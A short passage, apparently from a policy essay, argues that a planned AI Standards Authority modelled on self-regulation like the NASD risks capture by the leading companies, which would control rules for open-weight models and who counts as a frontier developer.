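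Public governors and representatives of open-source developers would help, but the history of the NASD suggests that a supervisor also has to look for this kind of rule. Thomas already gives the supervisor control over the rules for open-weight models and over who counts as a frontier developer. The leading companies' commercial interests are strongest in those two decisions. In the planned Standards Authority, the three companies that stand to gain most would make both.
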